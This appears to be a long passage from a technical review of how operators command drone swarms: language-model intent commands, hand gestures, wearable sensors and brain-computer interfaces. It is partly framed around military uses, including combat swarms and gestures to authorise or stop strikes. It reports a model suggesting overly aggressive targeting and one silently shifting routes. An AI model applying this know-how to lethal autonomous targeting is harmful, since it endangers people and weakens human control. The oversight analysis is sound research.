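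Other Chinese groups have built similar systems. In *SWARM-LLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences guide a language model through separate stages of dividing, allocating and carrying out a task. *A real-time decision-making method for USV swarm area coverage* applies the idea to uncrewed boats patrolling around islands. The boats succeeded in more than 80% of long, complex missions on average and handled more than 70% of unexpected events. Both groups tested their systems in simulation. In *Chat with UAV*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with single drones. They gave planning and coding to separate models because a model that does both at once tends to mix them. A plan without code in it is easier for an operator to check before approving it.

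Research with a declared combat purpose is harder to assess. *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), from Beihang University and an aircraft manufacturer in Chengdu, proposed using a language model to help pilots command several combat drones. *Swarm Cooperation Decision-Making Based on Large Language Models* (Zou, Ding and colleagues, 2025), from Zhejiang University and a state-owned aircraft design institute in Chengdu, gave the model more of the decisions. The model receives a text description of the situation, allocates tasks and decides on positions in space. The team tried GPT and DeepSeek models in a simulator and reported that the method was feasible and effective.

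The PLA is clearly interested in DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools built on them. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025 described a Beihang patent filing for a method that uses DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions when it targets "low, slow, small" threats, meaning drones and light aircraft. These documents record what the military wants to buy and what an inventor wants to protect, so they are not evidence that a soldier can now give a swarm an order in ordinary Chinese.

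In the military literature that Cheung and Lau review, Chinese researchers report that one DeepSeek model sometimes suggested high-risk tactics, including assigning targets too aggressively. They also complain of small test samples and results that are hard to reproduce over a poor network. Others worry that nobody will be able to trace how such a model reached a decision, which would weaken human oversight. At the same time, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation counts planning and decision-making among the five core capabilities of an effective swarm, according to Liang (2026) in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*.

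### One sentence in, 37 pictures back

None of the Chinese studies measured how much checking the operator has to do after giving a short order. The best figures come from *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study by researchers at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology in Moscow and a co-author at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The operator types a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire." A language model chooses up to 15 places to inspect on an older map of the area and shows them to the operator. Ordinary software then divides the places among the drones so that the longest route is as short as possible. As the drones fly, a small model examines a picture every 16 metres and reports any that seem to show the incident.

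The swarm found the incident in 244 of 255 missions, or 95.7%. It inspected likely places rather than the whole area, a choice that the word "search" leaves open. A single drone took 505 seconds on average, whereas it would have needed 2,432 seconds to photograph the entire map in strips. Searching selectively also led to five of the 11 failures, in which the model had chosen no place near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In the other six, a drone passed over the incident but the small model didn't report it. An old map can show where houses are but not where a truck is now, and vehicle collisions were the hardest of the four types of incident to find. The swarm found them in 11 of 15 missions, although so few missions make the comparison uncertain.

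A mission counted as a success if at least one reported picture showed the incident, but the operator still had to find that picture, and the median mission returned 37. The median share of pictures that showed the incident ranged from 0.57 for wildfires to 0.95 for oil spills. If a wildfire mission returned 37 pictures, about 16 would be false alarms. At ten seconds per picture, an operator would need just over six minutes to check them all, about as long as three drones took to fly the mission. Raising the threshold for a report would reduce false alarms but cause more missed incidents. Sautenkov and colleagues suggest letting the operator adjust the threshold and grouping pictures of the same place into a single report.

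Adding drones does little to change this. The flight time for *N* drones was about 332 + 174/*N* seconds. The fixed 332 seconds is mostly the journey out and back, and only the other 174 seconds shrink as more drones share the work. A second drone therefore saves about 87 seconds, half the most that any number of extra drones could save.

In a prototype from the study, the language model wrote its own code for dispatching the drones, and one model rescaled the coordinates without any notice, which shifted every route. The drones would then have flown to different points from those an operator had approved on the map. The team took geometry away from the language model and gave it a fixed tool for dispatching the swarm. This makes approval more meaningful, because the drones fly to the places the operator saw. The study had no human participants, so it is unknown whether operators would notice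 a badly chosen place on the map. The researchers also set the reporting thresholds on the same maps they used for the test.

### Does stating intent preserve human control?

Supporters of intent-level commands can point out that commanders have always delegated. An officer who orders a company to hold a bridge is still in control of the soldiers without choosing where each one steps. By that reasoning, plotting twenty routes by hand is more tiring but gives the operator no better control. Ji and colleagues argue that plotting routes this way turns a commander into a low-level programmer. An operator who doesn't have to enter waypoints has more time to consider what the swarm has found and whether the mission still makes sense.

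The speed of drone warfare strengthens this case. Writers in the PLA's official newspaper have argued that it is too fast for China's chain of command, and have cited Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). American analysts quoted there doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves. That debate is about delegating to people. A leadership that distrusts independent officers may also distrust independent machines, or it may prefer machines because it can set their limits in advance.

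The reply is that software may resolve an ambiguous order in a way the person didn't foresee. A soldier told to "report vehicles" has had the same training as the officer, knows why the officer is asking, and can call back to check whether a tractor counts. The soldier can also object to the order and be held responsible for the result. A language model may choose the most likely reading and carry on without indicating that the order was ambiguous. Among twenty soldiers, at least one would probably ask what the order meant, but a model can apply its reading to all twenty drones at once.

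People misread orders too. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan ordered the British cavalry to stop the enemy carrying away "the guns". He could see the guns he meant from the heights, but the cavalry commanders in the valley could not, and the Light Brigade charged the wrong battery. Delegation to humans works tolerably well because armies have adopted practices such as shared training, repeating orders back and setting explicit limits on what a subordinate may do. The analogy supports intent-level commands only to the extent that an interface provides equivalent safeguards.

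The argument from delegation is convincing for choices the operator would happily leave to anyone, but much weaker for choices about what the order means. If forty sets of routes would all cover the valley in time, the operator loses nothing when software picks one. But an operator who wanted parked trucks included, and doesn't know that the software left them out, has not controlled that part of the search. A second flight may be enough to correct the mistake when the order is to report vehicles, but a swarm ordered to destroy them could make a mistake that nobody can reverse.

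Designers can narrow the gap by having the software state its interpretation before it plans, for example, "I will look for moving and parked vehicles, but not under trees." Operators can check that more easily than a page of routes. The software could also ask about the one or two points most likely to matter, although too many questions would use up the time the short order saved. Researchers could test this by asking operators to write down what they mean by an order, inserting deliberate misreadings into some of the plans, and counting how many the operators catch. Sautenkov and colleagues plan a user study that compares one-sentence orders with manual route planning and measures how well people detect errors.

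## How are hand gestures turned into swarm commands?

A gesture is less open to interpretation than a sentence because the software only has to match it to one command on a short list. When an operator makes the sign for a line formation, the swarm forms a line or, if the software misreads the hand, carries out another command on the list. Operators cannot give commands that the designers did not include.

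Software can read hand gestures in two ways. A camera can record the hand's shape or movement, or a device worn on the hand, wrist or forearm can measure motion, strain or muscle activity.

### From a raised hand to a formation

The Chinese camera systems follow a basic sequence of detecting a hand, classifying the gesture and looking up a command. *HGIC* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an American paper from Kent State, Cornell and Binghamton universities, describes every step of a camera system for groups of drones that uses the same sequence.

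An ordinary colour camera films the operator's hand as it makes a sign, such as the one for a V formation. A hand-tracking program called MediaPipe marks 21 points on the hand in each frame, including the fingertips and the centre of the palm. One neural network recognises still poses from the arrangement of the points, and another recognises movements from how the points shift over time.

The software combines readings from multiple frames, because a hand moving from one pose to another can briefly look like a third. It keeps only readings that score at least 90%, in a buffer of 20, and gives recent ones more weight. It then issues the command for the gesture with the highest total weight and ignores the hand for 50 frames, so that an operator who holds the pose doesn't send the same command repeatedly.

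Each frame takes about 37 milliseconds to process, so the buffer fills in roughly 0.7 seconds and the blank period lasts just under two seconds. Without these delays, misreading even one frame in 10,000 would produce about ten false commands an hour, because the software would examine about 97,000 frames in that time.

A file of rules then translates the gesture into a command. The rules have separate modes for navigation, formations, tasks, configuration and safety. Some commands work only in their own mode, while others work in every mode and take priority. Modes let a few gestures cover more commands, but an operator who forgets which mode is active may give the wrong command.

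Finally, the control software calculates each drone's place in the V and the speed and direction needed to reach it without hitting its neighbours. One gesture is enough for any number of drones. In simulation, changing from a circle to a V took 35 seconds, far longer than recognising the gesture, and caused two collisions.

Eight people tried the system and answered a questionnaire. Seven found gestures more convenient than a keyboard and mouse, and two were dissatisfied with the recognition speed. The study didn't compare their errors or times between the two methods, and no real drones flew.

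### Why 99% accuracy can mislead

Hu and colleagues report accuracy of up to 99% on images held back from training. Gesture studies often report such figures, which can be poor guides to performance in flight. Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026), in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, tested a different type of classifier in several ways at Université Paris-Saclay. It also works from MediaPipe's 21 hand points, and it recognised seven gestures for a single small drone, including left, right, forward and back.

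| Test | Frames classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Frames from the same recording session as the training data | 99.7% |
| Frames from a session left out of training (average of four) | 91.0% |
| The drone's own video, with the drone on the ground | 78.3% |
| The drone's own video, with the drone hovering | 85.0% |

The first figure is so high because a video of someone holding a pose contains many nearly identical frames. If researchers divide those frames at random between training and testing, the test images are close copies of the training images. All the recordings also came from one operator, so the results would probably be worse for other people.

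In flight, the classifier was 85.0% accurate overall, but it recognised "back" in only 34% of frames and read it as "left" in 33% and "right" in 30%. A majority vote over each six-second hold raised overall accuracy only to 90.5%. Voting corrects occasional misreadings, but it can't reliably correct the readings of a gesture like "back", for which two wrong answers were each almost as common as the right one. Holding the pose for longer would do little to fix this.

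A gesture-controlled drone may also respond to the wrong person. Salih and colleagues added face recognition so that the drone would accept commands only when its registered operator was in view. However, the software checked the face and the hand separately, so a bystander could still give a command while the operator was in view. In flight, the check also failed to recognise the real operator in 19.3% of frames. A swarm used among soldiers standing close together would need some way to identify who was making each gesture.

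### Chinese camera systems

Much of the Chinese camera research concerns a single drone. In a 2024 teaching experiment, Wei, Li and colleagues flew a drone with hand gestures recognised by YOLOv5, a widely used program for finding objects in images. They built a dataset of more than 2,500 images from five settings and reported high accuracy, including in new settings. Gestures are harder to recognise from a distance, because a hand that fills the picture at two metres is tiny at twenty. To help with this problem, Lu, Xu and colleagues assembled 2,280 labelled images in *A benchmark dataset and lightweight model for multi-distance gesture recognition*. They blame slow progress on the lack of large datasets. Neither of these two datasets is large by the standards of modern image recognition.

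Hu (2025), who is based in Wuhan, built a platform for training and assessing students, described in *Integrated UAV Swarm and Human-Machine Interaction Platform for Real-Time Mobile Training*. Students use gestures and speech on mobile devices to practise formation flying and obstacle avoidance with a simulated swarm.

*Design and Implementation of Gesture Interaction for a Command and Control System* (Gao, Fu and Li, 2024) has the clearest military purpose of these studies, but its gestures control displays rather than drones. They swap the pages on two screens, change tabs, scroll through tables and zoom a map, which could help a commander find information but doesn't send orders to anyone. Gao, Fu and Li worked at the China Institute of Marine Technology and Economy in Beijing, with money from a fund for advance research on equipment. In their test, fifteen people each made ten gestures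 three times, and the system responded correctly in 427 of 450 attempts (94.9%).

Even that result depended on controlled conditions. Participants sat upright at a desk and held one palm 5 to 10 centimetres above it, within view of a small sensor. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that optical sensors are sensitive to lighting and confine the user to a limited space, and that accuracy needs to improve for complex gestures and unfamiliar situations.

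Researchers outside China have used gestures to direct groups of real drones. *Human-Swarm Interaction with a Gesture-Controlled Aerial Robot Formation for Safety Monitoring Applications* (Silano, Krátký and colleagues, 2023) describes a European system in which a leader drone watches a person working at height and reads the person's gestures, while the other drones keep formation around it. The team later flew three real drones in a mock-up of a work site, where the person could order movements and start other tasks without a radio or special markers (Krátký, Silano and colleagues, 2025). Because the leader must see the person's hand, the system suits a maintenance worker on a pylon much better than an operator several kilometres from the swarm.

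### Reading the hand without a camera

A wearable device can send commands over a radio link, so the drones don't need to see the operator. You, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Wearable Gesture Recognition for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, surveyed the technology at North University of China in Taiyuan. One co-author belongs to PLA Unit 32382 in Beijing, and the review mentions battlefield reconnaissance and the spread of intelligent weapons. It compares five kinds of sensor:

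| Sensor | What it measures | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle (EMG) | Electrical activity when muscles contract | Weak signals, sweat, fatigue and poor contact with the skin |
| Strain | Bending or pressure as the hand moves | Needs adjusting for each user, and heat and humidity affect it |
| Motion | Rotation and acceleration | Misses fine finger movements and has to detect when a gesture starts |
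| Ultrasound | Changes in sound waves caused by hand movement | The signal fades quickly in air |
| Optical | Light reflected from the skin, which changes with blood flow | Outside light and movement interfere |

According to the review, cameras are unsuitable where control has to be fast and safe, because hands overlap, leave the picture or make similar shapes. The review also distinguishes still gestures from moving ones. A still pose is enough to switch a drone between flight modes, but continuous control of its attitude requires software that can follow a movement. Intent-level commands to a swarm resemble mode changes, so still poses may be enough for many of them.

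The same group's experiment with muscle signals shows how the wearable route works. In *Research on EMG Signals Gesture Recognition Based on Migration Learning Strategy* (You, Han and colleagues, 2024), a sensor on the forearm takes 38,400 readings a second. A filter removes slow drift by calculating

*y*ᵢ = 0.8*y*ᵢ₋₁ + 0.8(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *x* is the raw reading and *y* the filtered one. A steady signal fades because the difference between successive readings is zero, while a sudden contraction stands out. The software then averages the squares of the readings over a short window. If this value, the signal's energy, falls below a threshold, the software stops recording, which keeps a relaxed arm from sending commands.

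A neural network designed for sequences estimates the probability of each of six movements. Raising or lowering the forearm sends the drone up or down, moving it forwards or backwards moves the drone the same way, and rotating it turns the drone left or right. The drone moves at 0.3 metres a second while the operator holds a gesture.

Muscle signals vary so much from person to person that a network trained on one group may do badly on someone new. The researchers trained their network on 6,000 recordings from ten volunteers, then adjusted it with a smaller set. With 20 repetitions of each gesture in the smaller set, it reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 58.2% for a network trained without the earlier recordings. A new soldier could therefore set up a device by making 120 movements rather than thousands.

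An accuracy of 80.2% is still low. If errors were independent, an operator would get through ten gestures without a mistake only about 11% of the time. That may be tolerable for steering, since the operator can see the drone go the wrong way and correct it. Ten people with no drone experience steered a simulated drone around obstacles faster with the armband than with an Xbox controller, even counting time lost to misread gestures. Experienced pilots might have done better with the controller. You and colleagues want a larger set of training gestures, and higher accuracy to make flight steadier and safer.

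A glove can distinguish far more gestures. *Wearable gesture control design for unmanned aerial vehicle based on multi-sensor fusion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Hebei University of Technology, with a co-author from the 54th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. Flexible optical fibres detect bending and inertial sensors detect motion. A small processor in the glove recognises the gesture, so the glove transmits a command rather than a stream of measurements. In simulation, it recognised 32 still gestures with 99.7% accuracy and 13 moving ones with 99.9%. The real flight tests used only one drone, which completed its tasks, responded quickly and flew stably.

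Other groups are trying to make wearables more comfortable. *A Fully Biomimetic Flexible Sensor Inspired by the Natural Layered Structure* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a breathable sensor that draws moisture away from the skin and responds to pressure in 57 milliseconds. Researchers at the China University of Petroleum used such sensors on the fingers to steer a single drone, and imagine special-forces soldiers using discreet gestures for reconnaissance. NUDT has also tested a wristband that recognises five gestures.

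### Gloves, darkness and tired arms

A soldier may have to give commands in thick gloves, at night, after hours of carrying equipment. Ordinary gloves change the hand's outline on camera and could prevent a sensor glove from fitting. A forearm band avoids both problems because it measures muscle activity above the glove, although stiff fingers may produce signals that differ from the training data. Wearable devices also work in the dark, as do infrared cameras, but the cameras still need a clear view of the hand.

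Muscle sensors are more vulnerable to changes in the body. Sweat alters their contact with the skin, tired muscles produce different signals, and a band put back on in a slightly different place picks up signals from different muscles. Ordinary movement can also interfere. *Wearable Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Integrated Hand Intentions Decoding in Dynamic Teleoperation* (2026) reports that rotating the wrist while making a gesture degrades recognition, even with a 64-channel armband. Motion sensors are a possible substitute. *A Comparative Study of EMG- and IMU-based Gesture Recognition* (2025) found that they could replace muscle sensors for still gestures, but it leaves for future work arm movement, displaced sensors and long-term use, all of which a soldier in the field would encounter.

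The gesture vocabulary is small partly for technical reasons and partly because an operator has to remember each gesture and perform it consistently under stress. In *Enhancing Gesture-Based Human-Drone Interaction in Emergency Scenarios*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that many earlier studies used gesture sets chosen by experts. In their Beihang University study, they instead asked users to propose gestures for emergencies, which may make the gestures easier to remember.

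Designers can get more commands from a set of gestures by combining them. Ten gestures in sequences of two give 100 possible commands, but if the software recognises each gesture 95% of the time, it gets both right only about 90% of the time. It also has to wait between gestures. Even the Hebei glove's 45 gestures would be too few to give each of 48 drones its own sign.

Speech could supply the missing detail. The system in *Multimodal Fusion of Voice and Gesture Data for UAV Control* adjusts how much weight it gives to each input. In a virtual environment, it recognised 95.9% of commands, more than with voice or gestures alone. However, gestures are attractive near an enemy because they are silent, and adding speech would lose that advantage.

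### Steering, and what pointing could add

The drone gestures in these studies reach only the first level of influence, steering. They move a drone, change a formation or start a task. *Fluidic Body* (2026), a paper on directing robot swarms by hand, likewise finds that, across many methods, the operator mostly specifies geometry, such as a place to reach or a shape to hold. Its own method is also steering, but it gives richer control over behaviour by treating the swarm as a fluid whose properties the hand can change, for example to make the robots flow around obstacles or push objects.

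The American system includes a command to chase a target. In its simulation, the target is another drone, which the pursuers start tracking once it comes within range. Hu and colleagues describe no gesture for choosing among several targets, so the operator orders the chase but leaves the choice of target to the software.

An operator could choose an object by pointing at it, but pointing across open ground is imprecise. For someone whose eyes are 1.7 metres above a flat field, a truck 50 metres away is about two degrees below the horizontal. If the arm is one degree too high, it points at ground about 100 metres away. In the Paris-Saclay experiment, a simpler rule that read the direction of the index finger also had trouble with depth. It recognised "left" and "right" in at least 97% of frames, but "forward" in none and "back" in fewer than 1%, because it had to infer depth from changes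 in the hand's apparent size.

Pointing at a map would work at any distance from the swarm. If a screen 60 centimetres wide shows four kilometres of valley, an error of one centimetre moves the selected point by 67 metres. Zooming in until the screen shows 400 metres reduces the error to less than seven metres, so the map gestures that Gao and colleagues tested could be useful before pointing. The software could also snap the selection to the nearest detected vehicle, but that might be the bus rather than the truck, so it would have to highlight the vehicle and show its picture before the operator confirmed.

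Gestures could in principle authorise or stop a strike, but the two commands would need different safeguards. Because a false authorisation could kill someone, the software should require a long, deliberate gesture that resembles no other. A brief gesture should be enough to stop a strike, since a false stop usually means only that the drone has to repeat its attack run. The American system has a two-second blank period between any two commands. With that delay, an attacking drone flying at 19 metres a second, the speed of NUDT's fixed-wing drones, would travel about 38 metres before the software began checking for the stop gesture.

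## How does a brain signal become a swarm command?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns measured brain activity into commands for a device. It is silent, like a gesture, and leaves the operator's hands free for other work. Most BCIs, like gesture systems, recognize a short list of commands, but the signals they must distinguish are far fainter than hand movements.

Research on brain-controlled drones relies mainly on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *A survey on encoding and decoding technology of non-invasive brain-computer interface* (2023), a Chinese review, attributes the interest in non-invasive methods to their safety and portability. Electrodes implanted in the brain give clearer signals, but the need for surgery limits their use, as Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *Review of Non-invasive Brain-Computer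 Interfaces for Continuous Motor Control*.

### What an EEG cap can detect

These systems can't decode a thought such as "search the valley but keep away from the school" from an operator's brain signals. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of nerve cells, and the skull weakens and blurs that signal. Eye and face movements add electrical signals that are often much larger than those from the brain.

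Designers therefore choose a few mental or visual tasks that reliably change the EEG in ways software can recognise, and assign a command to each. An operator might imagine moving the left hand to make the swarm spread out and the right hand to bring it together. The software only has to detect which hand the operator is imagining moving. Only the designers' list of commands links each hand to a swarm movement, so the operator has to learn the pairings.

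Brain control of swarms began with small experiments in the United States. In *Brain-Swarm Interface (BSI)*, Suresh and Schwager (2016) let a user gather or spread a swarm with two mental states and steer it with eye movements. They tested this with three real robots and 128 simulated ones. In the same year, according to Mobility Engineering's *Drone Control*, Panagiotis Artemiadis tested a system in which one person used EEG and a joystick to guide three drones through a narrow loop.

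Suresh and Schwager's software used three scores that the headset's manufacturer calculates from the EEG, for "engagement", "meditation" and "excitement". During a 60-second training session, the user switched between two thoughts on a fixed schedule, and the software learned which scores went with each. It did not detect the idea of gathering or spreading, so a user who became excited for some other reason could presumably have scattered the robots by accident.

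### Imagined movement and flickering lights

When a person's hands are at rest, the brain areas that control them tend to produce a rhythm of roughly 8 to 13 cycles a second. Moving the right hand weakens this rhythm, mainly on the left side of the brain, and imagining the movement has a similar but smaller effect. Software can compare the two sides to tell an imagined left-hand movement from a right-hand one.

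This method needs no special display, and the operator can begin a command at any time. But people usually have to practise before their signals become consistent, and some never produce a clear pattern. Software also has trouble distinguishing more than a few imagined movements, so the method suits a choice such as left or right much better than a choice among forty search areas.

The main alternative uses the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP), the brain's rhythmic response to a flickering light. If someone looks at a square that flickers ten times a second, the visual areas at the back of the brain produce activity at 10 hertz and at multiples such as 20 hertz. A designer can put several squares on a screen, each flickering at its own rate and labeled with a command. The operator looks at "circle" or "return to base", and the software identifies the command from the matching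 rhythm in the EEG.

Researchers call imagined movement an active method, because the operator generates the signal without prompting, and SSVEP a reactive one, because the signal is a response to a flicker on the screen. SSVEP supports many more options and takes little training, but the operator has to keep looking at the flicker, which can be tiring and takes attention away from the map.

SSVEP shows where the operator is looking, but this is only indirect evidence of what the operator wants. People also look at things to read them, to compare them, or because something has moved. An interface that treated every long look as a command might send the swarm home while the operator was still reading the label for that command. Designers can reduce these mistakes by starting the flicker only when the operator asks for a menu, or by requiring a second selection to confirm the first.

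### Finding the matching rhythm

The brain's response to a flicker resembles a smooth wave. Software can therefore identify the option by comparing the EEG with sine and cosine waves at each possible frequency, as *Enhancing Target Recognition Performance in SSVEP Based Brain Computer Interfaces* explains. The traditional method is canonical correlation analysis.

Let *X* be the EEG recording, arranged as a table with one row for each electrode and one column for each moment. For an option that flickers at frequency *f*, the software builds a second table, *Y*(*f*), from reference waves:

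sin(2π*ft*), cos(2π*ft*), sin(4π*ft*), cos(4π*ft*), and so on,

where *t* is time. The first pair of waves has the same frequency as the flicker, and the second pair has twice that frequency. The software then calculates

ρ(*f*) = the largest possible correlation between *a*ᵀ*X* and *b*ᵀ*Y*(*f*).

Here *a* is a set of weights for the electrodes and *b* is a set of weights for the reference waves. Multiplying each table by its weights combines its rows into a single wave. The software looks for the weights that make the two combined waves as similar as possible. It repeats the calculation for every option's frequency and chooses the one with the highest ρ.

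The weights let the software count some electrodes more than others without knowing in advance how much of the response each one carries. Electrodes near the visual areas usually carry more than those at the front of the head. The weights also let the software match the rhythm without knowing how far the brain's response lags behind the flicker, because a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency is a wave of that frequency shifted in time.

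Suppose four squares flicker at 8, 10, 12 and 15 hertz, and the scores for a recording are 0.22, 0.61, 0.25 and 0.19. The software chooses 10 hertz, the highest score, and sends the command on that square. If the operator had been looking at the map instead, the scores might have been 0.20, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.19, and the software would still have chosen 10 hertz. A practical system therefore needs to require a minimum score, or a minimum lead over the second-highest score, before it sends a command to the swarm.

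Larger menus make the comparison harder because the flicker frequencies may have to be closer together. Waves of 10 and 12 hertz drift apart by two full cycles every second, but waves of 10 and 10.2 hertz take five seconds to drift apart by one. If forty options share a narrow range of frequencies, the operator may need to look for longer, or designers may need to give the software other clues, such as by starting neighbouring flickers at different points in their cycles or calibrating the software with recordings from that operator.

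### How much information a selection conveys

Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare these interfaces. Guessing between two options is right half the time, while guessing among forty is right only 2.5% of the time. Researchers often use the information transfer rate, which combines the number of options, the accuracy and the time that each selection takes. The information in one selection, measured in bits, is

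*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)],

where *N* is the number of options and *P* is the probability that the software identifies the right one. One bit is the information in a perfectly reliable answer to a question with two equally likely answers. The first term is the information in a perfect selection, and the other terms subtract what errors cost.

Suppose a menu has 40 options, and each selection takes four seconds and is correct 90% of the time. A perfect selection would convey log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, but errors reduce this by about one bit, to 4.3. At 15 selections a minute, the rate is 65 bits a minute. Forty options is realistic, since the flickering keyboards researchers use for spelling often have 40 keys.

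| Options | Accuracy | Seconds per selection | Bits per selection | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4 | 0.28 | 4 |
| 4 | 90% | 4 | 1.4 | 21 |
| 40 | 90% | 4 | 4.3 | 65 |
| 40 | 70% | 2 | 2.9 | 86 |

All four interfaces in the table are hypothetical. A virtual-reality interface for drone swarms reached 90% accuracy in 2023. At that accuracy, each selection conveys three times as much information with 40 options as with four. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the operator was choosing among a few formations or all the search areas on a map.

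The last row shows that a high rate can also be misleading. Halving the selection time raises the rate from 65 to 86 bits a minute, even though accuracy falls to 70%. A person spelling a message might accept that tradeoff and correct the wrong letters. An operator who gives a swarm ten commands could expect about three to be wrong, and the swarm may start to act on them before anyone notices.

Asking the operator to confirm each command reduces mistakes but slows the operator down. Suppose the software highlights its choice, asks the operator to accept or reject it, and reads that answer correctly 95% of the time. If the first selection is 90% accurate, a wrong command would get through in 0.5% of attempts (10% × 5%). The software would also discard a correct choice in 4.5% of attempts (90% × 5%), and every command would take two selections. The calculation assumes that the operator notices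 each mistake, which requires both attention and a working interface.

The formula assumes that the operator is equally likely to want any option and that wrong selections are spread evenly across the others. Real menus rarely meet these assumptions, because operators use some commands constantly and software tends to confuse neighbouring frequencies. Researchers may also leave out of the calculation the time a person needs to find the right square among forty, or to work out which command the situation calls for. The rate does not measure whether the operator understood the choice.

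### From a selection to a mission

At 65 bits a minute, an operator cannot describe a complicated mission from scratch. Suppose each of twenty drones needs five waypoints on a map divided into a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. Each waypoint takes about 20 bits, so the whole plan needs about 2,000 bits and roughly half an hour to send, not counting heights, timing or changes of plan.

Spelling out an order is quicker but still slow. "Search this area and report vehicles" has 36 characters, including spaces. At four seconds per character, typing it with flickering keys would take nearly two and a half minutes, and about four characters would be wrong. A language model could correct the spelling and plan the mission, but it would also have to interpret the order.

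A menu solves the problem by storing most of the information in the software beforehand. If the designers have prepared forty missions, the operator can start any of them in four seconds. Selecting an area and then a task gives 1,600 combinations in eight seconds, but the software would identify both selections correctly only 81% of the time. In either case, the operator chooses among plans that someone else wrote, or names a goal and leaves the rest to the swarm's autonomy.

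Engineers can give the operator more commands to choose from. The review by Xu and colleagues cites a 2020 interface with more than 100 command codes, which combined SSVEP with the P300, a brain response that appears about 300 milliseconds after an event the person has been waiting for. But doubling the number of options adds only one bit of information per selection, even if every selection is correct, and it makes the operator search a busier screen.

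In the United States, Canal, Diaz-Mercado and colleagues (2022) took a different approach in *A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control*. Their swarm could take 60 formations, which differed in horizontal and vertical position, number of sides and size. The designers put the formations in a fixed order, like words in a dictionary. The swarm forms the middle one, and the operator imagines moving the left hand if the desired formation comes earlier or the right hand if it comes later. The software then updates the probability of every formation and shows the new middle one.

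Six answers would be enough to find any of the 60 formations if every answer were read correctly. If the software read the imagined movements correctly 80% of the time, each answer would convey only 0.28 bits, and the operator would need at least 21 answers on average. At four seconds each, that is nearly a minute and a half. People found the ordering easy. In an online test, 150 participants using a mouse instead of EEG sorted pairs of formations with a median accuracy of 99.3%. The weak brain signal is therefore the main constraint, and the operator can still reach only the formations in the dictionary.

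Continuous control would not need a menu. The software can turn a series of classifications into movement, so that repeated "left" signals add up to a turn, or it can estimate a speed or position directly from the EEG. According to Xu and colleagues, non-invasive interfaces can support both, and researchers have moved from cursors on a screen to wheelchairs, robotic arms and uncrewed vehicles. But EEG signals change over time, so software that works well in one session may do worse later, and many studies still take place in controlled settings. Canal and colleagues add that each extra dimension of movement needs its own independent brain signal, which typically limits EEG to three dimensions. Three might be enough to fly one drone or move the centre of a swarm, but it is far too few to control twenty drones separately.

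### How NUDT divided control between people and robots

Lan, Li and colleagues at NUDT reviewed the field in *A survey of brain-computer interface-based unmanned aerial vehicle control systems* (2023). Other NUDT researchers had already experimented with brain control of robot groups. Their designs combine the operator's signal with the robots' decisions, since either may be wrong.

*Shared Control Based on a Brain-Computer Interface for Human-Multirobot Cooperation* (2021) applies this idea to movement, with firefighting as the example. The framework has two layers. The upper layer uses an "intention field" to merge the person's intention with the robots' into a shared one. The lower layer works out how each robot should move by blending velocities for following the shared intention, keeping formation and avoiding obstacles.

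Suppose the shared intention is to move east towards a fire at one metre a second, but a robot must move north at the same speed to avoid burning debris. Adding the two velocities would send the robot north-east at about 1.4 metres a second. The operator influences the direction without having to steer around the debris, and a misread brain signal can't easily drive a robot into it. However, the robot may go somewhere the operator didn't choose. The researchers tested the framework in simulation and with real robots, and concluded that it avoided weaknesses of relying on either source of control alone.

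NUDT's other main design from this period concerns decisions rather than movement. Robots with faulty sensors or slow communications may have different pictures of the same scene and so prefer different strategies. National University of Defense Technology's *Brain-computer interface based method and system for human-multirobot shared control* (2020), a patent, sets out a procedure for settling the disagreement:

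1. Each robot chooses a strategy from its own picture of the scene and sends it to a designated robot or control terminal.
2. The robot or terminal combines these strategies into one recommendation and shows it to the operator.
3. The operator approves the recommendation or rejects it through the brain-computer interface.
4. If the operator rejects it and chooses another, the system combines the operator's choice with the robots' strategies to produce a final one.

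The last step is unusual because the operator's choice enters the calculation as another opinion instead of replacing the robots' recommendation. In their 2021 work on strategic consensus among robots with differing "world models", the NUDT researchers based the calculation on opinion dynamics, which are mathematical models of how members of a group influence each other's views. In the simplest models, each member repeatedly moves towards a weighted average of the opinions around it.

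A simple average can show how the operator's weight affects the group's decision. Suppose five robots have to choose between a northern and a southern route, and score their preferences from 0 (north) to 1 (south). If their scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.28 and they go north. The operator disagrees and chooses south, which counts as 1. If the operator's score has the same weight as one robot's, the average rises only to 0.40 and the group still goes north, but if it has the weight of three robots, the average rises to 0.55 and the group goes south.

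Obeying every signal is risky because the operator may be mistaken, and at 90% accuracy one correction in ten would be a command the operator never gave. In extensive simulations, the NUDT team found that the combined method chose the correct strategy more often than the robots or the person alone. Combining sources works best when they make different mistakes, as a person watching a map and a robot with a faulty sensor may well do.

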